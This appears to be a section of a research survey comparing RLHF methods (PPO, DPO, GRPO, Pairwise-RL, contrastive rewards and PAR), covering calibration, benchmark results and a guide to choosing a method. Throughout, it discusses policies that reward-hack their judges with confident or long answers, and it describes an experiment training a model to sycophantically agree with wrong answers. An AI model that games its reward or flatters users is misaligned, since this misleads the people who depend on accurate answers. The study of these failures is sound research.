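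Training can also make a policy overconfident when the judge does not favour confident wording. As in the egg example, a small $\beta$ turns a mild preference into near certainty, even if the reward model is perfectly calibrated, and DPO has the same optimum. Xiao, Hou and colleagues call this *preference collapse*. They argue that it also happens on multiple-choice questions, where the policy puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. Their calibration plots are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by varying $\beta$ or the length of preference training.

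Their remedy is to follow preference training with a short round of supervised training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. They tried it on three models trained with DPO and on Vicuna-7B, which they class as RLHF-trained, and measured ECE on 2,000 further questions from the same datasets.

| Model | ECE before | With temperature scaling | After supervised training | Accuracy before and after |
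|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4%, 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3%, 65.1% |

The loss in quality was again small. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's chat answers to the original's in 46% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. On questions from a different dataset, supervised training was clearly better than temperature scaling for Olmo and Mistral, no better for Llama and slightly worse for Vicuna. These results don't show whether confidence in free text improved.

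A version that also trains on the question text raised Llama's accuracy to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090. Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain the higher ECE with a theory that perfect calibration is impossible above some level of accuracy. No such limit can hold in principle for the confidence calibration in the table, because a model that is right 83% of the time and gives every chosen answer a probability of 0.83 has an ECE of 0.

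GRPO can add overconfidence because it divides by the standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained a toy model to forecast random events. With GRPO, the model's ECE was 0.24, and its forecasts went to the highest or lowest value available. With PPO, RLOO, or GRPO without the division, ECE was below 0.01.

Suppose the reward is minus the squared error, an event happens 70% of the time, and the policy's forecast is $q$. When the event happens, the reward pushes the forecast up in proportion to $1-q$, and otherwise it pushes the forecast down in proportion to $q$. The two balance when $0.7(1-q) = 0.3q$, which gives $q = 0.7$. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push the same size, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and $q$ keeps rising.

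### The same model after different kinds of training

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. They measured confidence as the probability of the label the model chose or, for maths and trivia, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model if its answer was correct.

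| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but both methods lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that supervised training repairs calibration and that more GRPO or DPO largely doesn't. The DPO pairs contrasted correct labels with wrong or empty ones, so they did not record human preferences.

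The repair makes confidence more useful. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because almost all its confidence values were extreme. After supervised training, the same change raised the rate from 2% to 84%.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar split. Supervised training cut ECE to about 7% on CommonsenseQA. GRPO was on average 3% more accurate, but it left the starting model's overconfidence almost unchanged.

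Post-training looks much worse when tuned models are compared with pretrained ones. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions. ECE ranged from 0.017 to 0.097 for the pretrained models and from 0.262 to 0.400 for the tuned ones. The tuned models also gave wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 10 to 35 times as often. An uncertainty measure based on agreement between samples detected errors with an AUROC of 0.78 for the pretrained models but 0.51, close to chance, for the tuned ones.

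Some of that increase comes from the prompt format. Without the chat template, the tuned Mistral-7B made 864 confident errors instead of 1,630, compared with 63 for the pretrained model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights explain most of the increase, but by their own counts, about 51% of the extra errors remained without the template for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. They also averaged token probabilities, so if the template led to longer answers, that alone could have raised measured confidence.

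Their DPO experiment isolates the effect of preference training better. One pass through the data barely changed the tuned Mistral-7B's confident errors, which went from 1,615 to 1,630. But repeating the data raised ECE from 0.282 to 0.410 and lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 42.9% by the tenth pass. Capping the margin in the DPO loss, with a lower cap where the reference policy was uncertain, kept accuracy at 47.6% and reduced confident errors by 31% at the tenth pass. ECE still rose to 0.363, so the cap only slowed the decline in calibration.

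Even a reward designed to encourage false confidence may have little effect on calibration in a short training run. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 after ordinary supervised training and 0.103 after the sycophantic training. The sycophantic model's differences from the other two are well within chance ($p = 0.38$ against the starting model and 0.41 against the supervised one), so the experiment did not show a collapse in calibration.

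The experiment trained one model for only 750 steps, and that model often corrected the planted answers before training. The test also measured letter probabilities on questions without planted answers, so it could have missed a change in how the policy responds to a user who is wrong. A calibration correction fitted to 200 held-out questions lowered the sycophantic model's ECE on the remaining questions from 0.107 to 0.042, below the starting model's 0.060 after correction.

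None of these studies measures confidence calibration after PPO with a pairwise judge, or in a model that judges its own answers. Calibration could plausibly suffer in both cases. Tripathi and colleagues found that off-the-shelf pairwise judges often switch to a losing answer after it is rewritten assertively, and a model that judges its own answers may approve the errors it is surest of.

### A calibrated judge and a confident wrong answer

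The problem would remain even if the judge's preference calibration were perfect. Suppose a prompt asks how long an ostrich egg takes to hard-boil, and the right answer is about 90 minutes. Answer C is "Thirty minutes." Answer D is "Probably about 90 minutes, though I'm not certain." Few labellers have boiled one, and 70% pick C. A judge that gives C a win probability of 0.70 matches the labellers' preferences exactly, and its ECE over many such pairs is 0.

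Suppose the policy initially writes each answer half the time, with D as the anchor. C has a reward of 0.70 and D has a reward of 0.50. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes C about 7.4 ($e^{2}$) times as often as D, or 88% of the time. Its accuracy on the question falls from 50% to 12%, but its confidence rises by every measure. The first word of C becomes more likely, more of the policy's samples agree, and its usual answer no longer contains a hedge.

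Recalibrating the judge cannot help, because 0.70 is already the correct prediction and the missing information is which answer is true. PPO-M could make matters worse, since it treats the answer labellers chose as the one that deserves high confidence. It would train the reward model to prefer "Thirty minutes" with a confidence of 9 to the same answer with a confidence of 2.

Reinforcement learning can improve calibration when a program or an answer key can check the answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares a reward for correct answers alone with one that also rewards well-calibrated stated confidence. Olmo 2 7B answered about 61% of HotpotQA questions correctly with either reward, but its ECE was 0.38 with the first and 0.09 with the second. On other datasets, its ECE was 0.48 and 0.20, respectively. *LoVeC* (2025) found that for long answers, GRPO with a reward for matching confidence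 to factual accuracy gave better-ordered confidence scores than DPO or supervised training. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning does not inevitably destroy calibration and that much depends on what it rewards.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three methods that use these rewards improved ECE during training but lowered AUROC, so confidence matched accuracy better on average but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The policies tried only a few different confidence values per question, so reinforcement learning had few alternatives to reinforce. Adding an earlier supervised stage that taught the policies to use more of the scale doubled the number of values they tried and improved both measures without reducing accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead trains the answer and the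 stated confidence on separate signals, and reports steadier training and less extreme confidence values.

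## How the pairwise methods compare with standard RLHF

### Pairwise-RL against PPO

Xu and colleagues compared Pairwise-RL with ordinary PPO on an in-house model with 70 billion parameters. On ByteDance's internal tests, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall and PPO scored 50.9. Pairwise-RL led in six of the seven categories, with its largest gains in language tasks (48.2 against 45.2), long texts (73.1 against 70.6) and reasoning (51.1 against 48.7). PPO was slightly ahead in science and technical subjects (59.2 against 58.8).

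The results on public benchmarks were more mixed:

| Benchmark | Subject | PPO | Pairwise-RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench | Reasoning from unfamiliar rules | 50.2 | 54.2 | +4.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 52.1 | 55.1 | +3.0 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 84.3 | 86.7 | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 74.1 | 74.9 | +0.8 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 82.5 | 82.9 | +0.4 |
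| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 88.3 | 88.4 | +0.1 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 90.5 | 90.0 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 47.4 | 45.9 | −1.5 |

The average gain is 1.1 points. The paper gives no error bars, and some of these differences amount to only a few questions. On GPQA, a gain of 3 points is about 13 more correct answers on the 448-question main set, or about 6 on the 198-question subset that many developers use. The model, the preference data and the internal tests are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

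Xu and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to less reward hacking, and those in instruction following and language tasks to a more accurate judge. Without independent ratings during training, it is unclear whether the PPO policy over-optimised at all. The reward-hacking explanation also fits the benchmarks unevenly, since scores on KOR-Bench and GPQA improved while MATH barely changed and BBH and LiveCodeBench fell.

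Both methods train a policy to give answers that people prefer. The eight public benchmarks, all of which have answers a program can check, could reveal damage from over-optimisation, but they can't show which policy's answers people prefer.

The comparison also changed four things at once: the judge's format, the use of an anchor, the bounded reward and the value model's input. In the tests on smaller models, leaving the anchor out of the value model's input, or using a random anchor instead of the best of 30, lowered the policy's score by more than the 1.4 points that separate the two methods. With a different value model or anchor, Pairwise-RL might have scored below PPO.

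The KL penalty may be another difference. Xu and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 for Pairwise-RL and give no separate value for PPO. PPO had little protection against over-optimising its scalar scores if it used the same coefficient, and its policy could change less if it used a larger one. They also measured the judge's accuracy advantage on a smaller model, so the size of that advantage in the main experiment is unknown.

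A cleaner test would start with PPO on raw scalar scores, then subtract the anchor's score, then pass the difference through a sigmoid, and finally replace the scalar model with a pairwise judge. Two other methods cover some of these steps.

### Adding a reference answer to a scalar reward

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested the subtraction without the sigmoid. Before PPO begins, the starting model writes $k$ answers to each prompt and the scalar model scores them. The policy's reward is its own score minus their average:

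$$r_{\text{contrastive}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x,y_j^{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If the egg answer scores 1.2 and the reference answers average 0.5, its reward is 0.7. The amount subtracted depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change the optimal policy, and any benefit must come from easier training.

Shen and colleagues also show, under simplifying assumptions, that the average contrastive reward shrinks on prompts where the reward model is unreliable. They conclude that such prompts influence training less. But the policy learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and subtracting a constant from those rewards does not change the differences.

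Llama 7B was trained on three preference datasets, and the resulting policies were compared using two public reward models, UltraRM and PairRM. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher ranking to the policy trained with contrastive rewards.

| Dataset | Against PPO (UltraRM) | Against PPO (PairRM) | Against DPO (UltraRM) | Against DPO (PairRM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | 54.4% | 77.2% | 75.2% | 70.5% |
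| Summaries | 74.0% | 75.5% | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Safety | 51.8% | 76.3% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

Contrastive rewards won every comparison, but the size of their gain over PPO depended on which reward model judged the outputs. The ranking of PPO and DPO also depended on the judge. PPO was harder to beat than DPO on all three datasets when UltraRM was the judge, and easier when PairRM was, even though both were trained on UltraFeedback.

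The human ratings are not fully independent of GPT-4, because people rated only the pairs that GPT-4 rated as a tie or judged differently when the order of the responses was swapped. Shen and colleagues report a margin over PPO of roughly 20 points. For helpfulness, their main results give a margin of 23.0 points between wins and losses, but their test of different sample sizes gives 18.5. The win, tie and loss rates behind the 23.0 are identical to those for the comparison with DPO on summarisation, so a copying error is likely. With about 100 prompts, such a margin has a standard error of around 9 points. GPT-4's ratings alone give a margin of 9.8 points.

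On Mistral-7B, contrastive rewards hardly changed the MT-Bench score (6.90, compared with 6.88 for PPO), but they made the model more resistant to harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for PPO.

Some of the gain may come from a change in the size of the rewards. Shen and colleagues found that dividing by a running standard deviation, as is usual, slowed learning, so they multiplied the contrastive reward by the ratio of the average raw reward to the average contrastive reward. At the start of training, the policy matches the starting model, so the average contrastive reward is close to zero and this ratio can be very large.

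Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), adds the sigmoid. In their UltraFeedback experiment, PPO with raw scores also collapsed on MT-Bench, scoring 1.93, compared with 4.56 for the starting model and 5.06 for PPO with PAR. PAR also did better than averaging the weights of five reward models, a defence that changes the reward model instead of the reward. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 70.8%, against 60.7% for weight averaging.

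PAR also helped with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that has a value model but no clipping. On Gemma2-2B, the final win rate against the starting model was 0.40 with raw scores and about 0.74 with PAR. This fits Fu and colleagues' view that large rewards make the value model less accurate. Their main comparison does not include subtraction without the sigmoid, so we cannot tell from it how much the sigmoid adds to contrastive rewards.

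The two methods seem to need different numbers of reference answers. Contrastive rewards beat PPO on helpfulness by 2.9 points with one reference answer, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. With PAR, one reference answer worked about as well as ten. The contrastive-reward figures come from a small human evaluation, so it is hard to tell whether the methods really differ.

These experiments weaken the case that stable training requires a pairwise judge. A developer who already has a scalar model can store one reference score per prompt and apply a sigmoid, with almost no extra computation. The pairwise judge may still improve accuracy, but Xu and colleagues cite PAR and contrastive rewards without comparing their method with either. The closest evidence is from *RRC*, where rewards from verdict probabilities beat scalar rewards on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse on WildBench.

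### DPO against PPO

DPO's clearest advantage is efficiency. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes it as faster than PPO and less demanding in computation and engineering effort. Whether DPO produces as good a policy as PPO has depended on the task, the data and how well the researchers tuned PPO.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined how much it matters that the preference data don't match the policy's own answers. They trained Llama 2 7B on a safety dataset and scored its answers with separate models for safety and helpfulness. Higher helpfulness scores are better, and 0 corresponds to a previously released model.

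| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on new answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
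| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Fine-tuning on safe answers from the preference dataset brought the starting model closer to that data, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16.4 points. Sampling new answers and labelling them with a reward model closed the rest of the safety gap with standard RLHF. DPO was still less helpful, so standard RLHF's advantage cannot come entirely from training on new samples. Removing pairs of two safe answers improved safety but reduced helpfulness, probably because the policy had learned from those pairs to prefer the more helpful answer.

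In ordinary dialogue, an independent reward model gave DPO a score of 0.611, repeated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Repeating DPO with new samples closed nearly two thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

The gap was much larger in programming. On CodeContest, the 34-billion-parameter starting model solved 15.2% of test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while repeated DPO lowered it to 3.2% and ordinary DPO to zero. The feedback came from software tests, so errors in a learned reward model could not have caused the difference.

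Repeated DPO also failed to improve the starting model on APPS, another programming benchmark, though some of its training data didn't come from the model. When the model couldn't solve a problem, Xu, Fu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. DPO therefore trained partly on code that the model was unlikely to write, whereas PPO trained only on the model's own attempts.

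PPO's success also depended heavily on tuning. On the easiest APPS problems, the starting model solved 38.6% within five attempts, while a basic version of PPO solved only 18.0%. PPO's result rose to 38.1% with advantages normalised across each batch, then to 42.3% with a larger batch, and to 44.4% when the reference policy was slowly updated towards the trained one. The same changes raised the dialogue score only from 0.706 to 0.718. A poor implementation of PPO could therefore score below DPO on one task and still score above it on another.

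DPO did better in Fu and colleagues' newer experiments. They trained four models on the helpfulness part of a public dialogue dataset and had GPT-5-nano compare the trained models' responses with those of the starting models on 256 prompts. With Llama3.1-8B, DPO reached a win rate of about 0.74, compared with 0.62 for GRPO using PAR. DPO also beat GRPO and A2C with Gemma2-9B. But with Qwen3-4B, DPO reached about 0.77, compared with 0.84 for GRPO using raw scores, and with Gemma2-2B, PPO using PAR beat DPO.

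These runs were short, with only about 4,300 examples for the three larger models, so they may have ended before DPO over-optimised. DPO's learning rate was also ten times PPO's with Llama and twenty times PPO's with Qwen, although it matched GRPO's in both cases. The results show that DPO is a serious baseline for dialogue, but they don't establish which method is best in general.

### Data coverage, fresh samples and the separate judge

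Comparisons of DPO with PPO change both the training algorithm and the data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) instead examines the effect of *online* training, in which the policy learns from answers it has just written. Online training clearly outperformed *offline* training on a fixed dataset, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the advantage by itself. Policies trained offline were better at identifying the preferred answer in a pair but worse at writing answers.

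In theory, RLHF's extra stage of training a separate reward model should not help. If that model can represent the same rewards as a DPO policy, fitting it to the same pairs gives DPO's implicit reward, and reinforcement learning on that reward produces the DPO policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence for perfect optimisation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They also point out that sampling from the policy creates no new human preferences, since the labels come from a model trained on the old ones.

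Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both offline and online training to find out why online training still does better. They fine-tuned Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, then trained a policy and a separate scalar reward model from the same starting weights on the same preference pairs. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new preference pair. The other training settings were identical.

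With GPT-4o judging the summaries, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used less preference data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels. Each result covers three training seeds.

The match between the data and the policy mattered more than the number of samples. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate. The original pairs came from many different models. When the researchers replaced them with pairs written by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o, offline DPO did about as well as a round of online training from the same starting model. Most of the advantage of that first online round therefore came from fresh samples. A further online round after DPO still helped, but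 it combined new samples with a separate judge, so it is unclear which was responsible.

In a best-of-$n$ test, each judge picks from the same set of summaries, so any difference in win rate comes from the judge. Using the DPO policy's implicit reward to pick among its own summaries improved the win rate, but using the separate scalar model improved it more. The scalar model was also more accurate on held-out pairs, although both were trained on the same data. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward closed only part of this accuracy gap.

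Swamy and colleagues attribute the judge's advantage to a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good summary takes a simpler rule than writing one. A reward model can learn that rule from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score highly under that reward model. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

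They also tested two tasks where this gap should be small. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, and online training gave no improvement.

Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. Predicting ROUGE-L requires guessing the wording of a reference summary that the judge is not given, so the judge may have been too inaccurate to help. Razin and colleagues' experiment with routes counts against the explanation, since a DPO policy could recognise correct routes almost perfectly but could not produce one.

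Whatever the reason for the judge's advantage, these comparisons give developers reason to prefer online training when their preference data comes from other models or covers the task poorly. They do little to explain Pairwise-RL's lead over PPO, because both methods use fresh samples and a separate judge. Swamy and colleagues suggest using pairwise judges to represent circular preferences, but they tested only scalar judges.

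### Choosing a method

In the table, standard RLHF and the anchor-based method use PPO, as in Pairwise-RL's main comparison, and the ranking-based method uses GRPO. Replacing PPO with GRPO in the first two removes the value model from both. The numbers of judge calls are for eight answers to one prompt.

| Method | Models in memory | Judge calls | Calibration it relies on | Usual over-optimisation | First check |
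|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Four: policy, reference policy, scalar model, value model | 8 | Correct score gaps within a prompt; comparable zero points until the value model adapts | Scores rise while answers become long, empty or incoherent | Compare scores with a gold evaluator's ratings at several snapshots, and try PAR |
| Anchor-based | Four: policy, reference policy, pairwise judge, value model | 16, with both orders | Accurate win probabilities, and anchors of similar quality | A confident tone or extra length that beats the anchor | Measure ECE on new answers paired with their anchors |
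| Ranking-based | Three: policy, reference policy, judge | 7 for one knockout tournament; 28 for all pairs; 64 for eight anchors | Correct order only; probabilities matter little | Tricks that win comparisons, including attacks on the other answer | Swap the order of answers, then test the policy against fixed opponents |
| DPO | Two: policy and reference policy; one if developers store the reference probabilities in advance | None | Labels that reflect how divided people are, since the margin sets the policy's odds | Probability moves to answers outside the dataset | Track the preferred answers' probability and have an independent judge rate early snapshots |
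| Single-model training | One, without a KL penalty | 1 long call to the policy itself | Meaningful gaps between its own scores, which training on order alone does not ensure | Errors shared by writer and judge; plausible, but not yet measured directly | Have people label its latest answers and compare their choices with its own scores |
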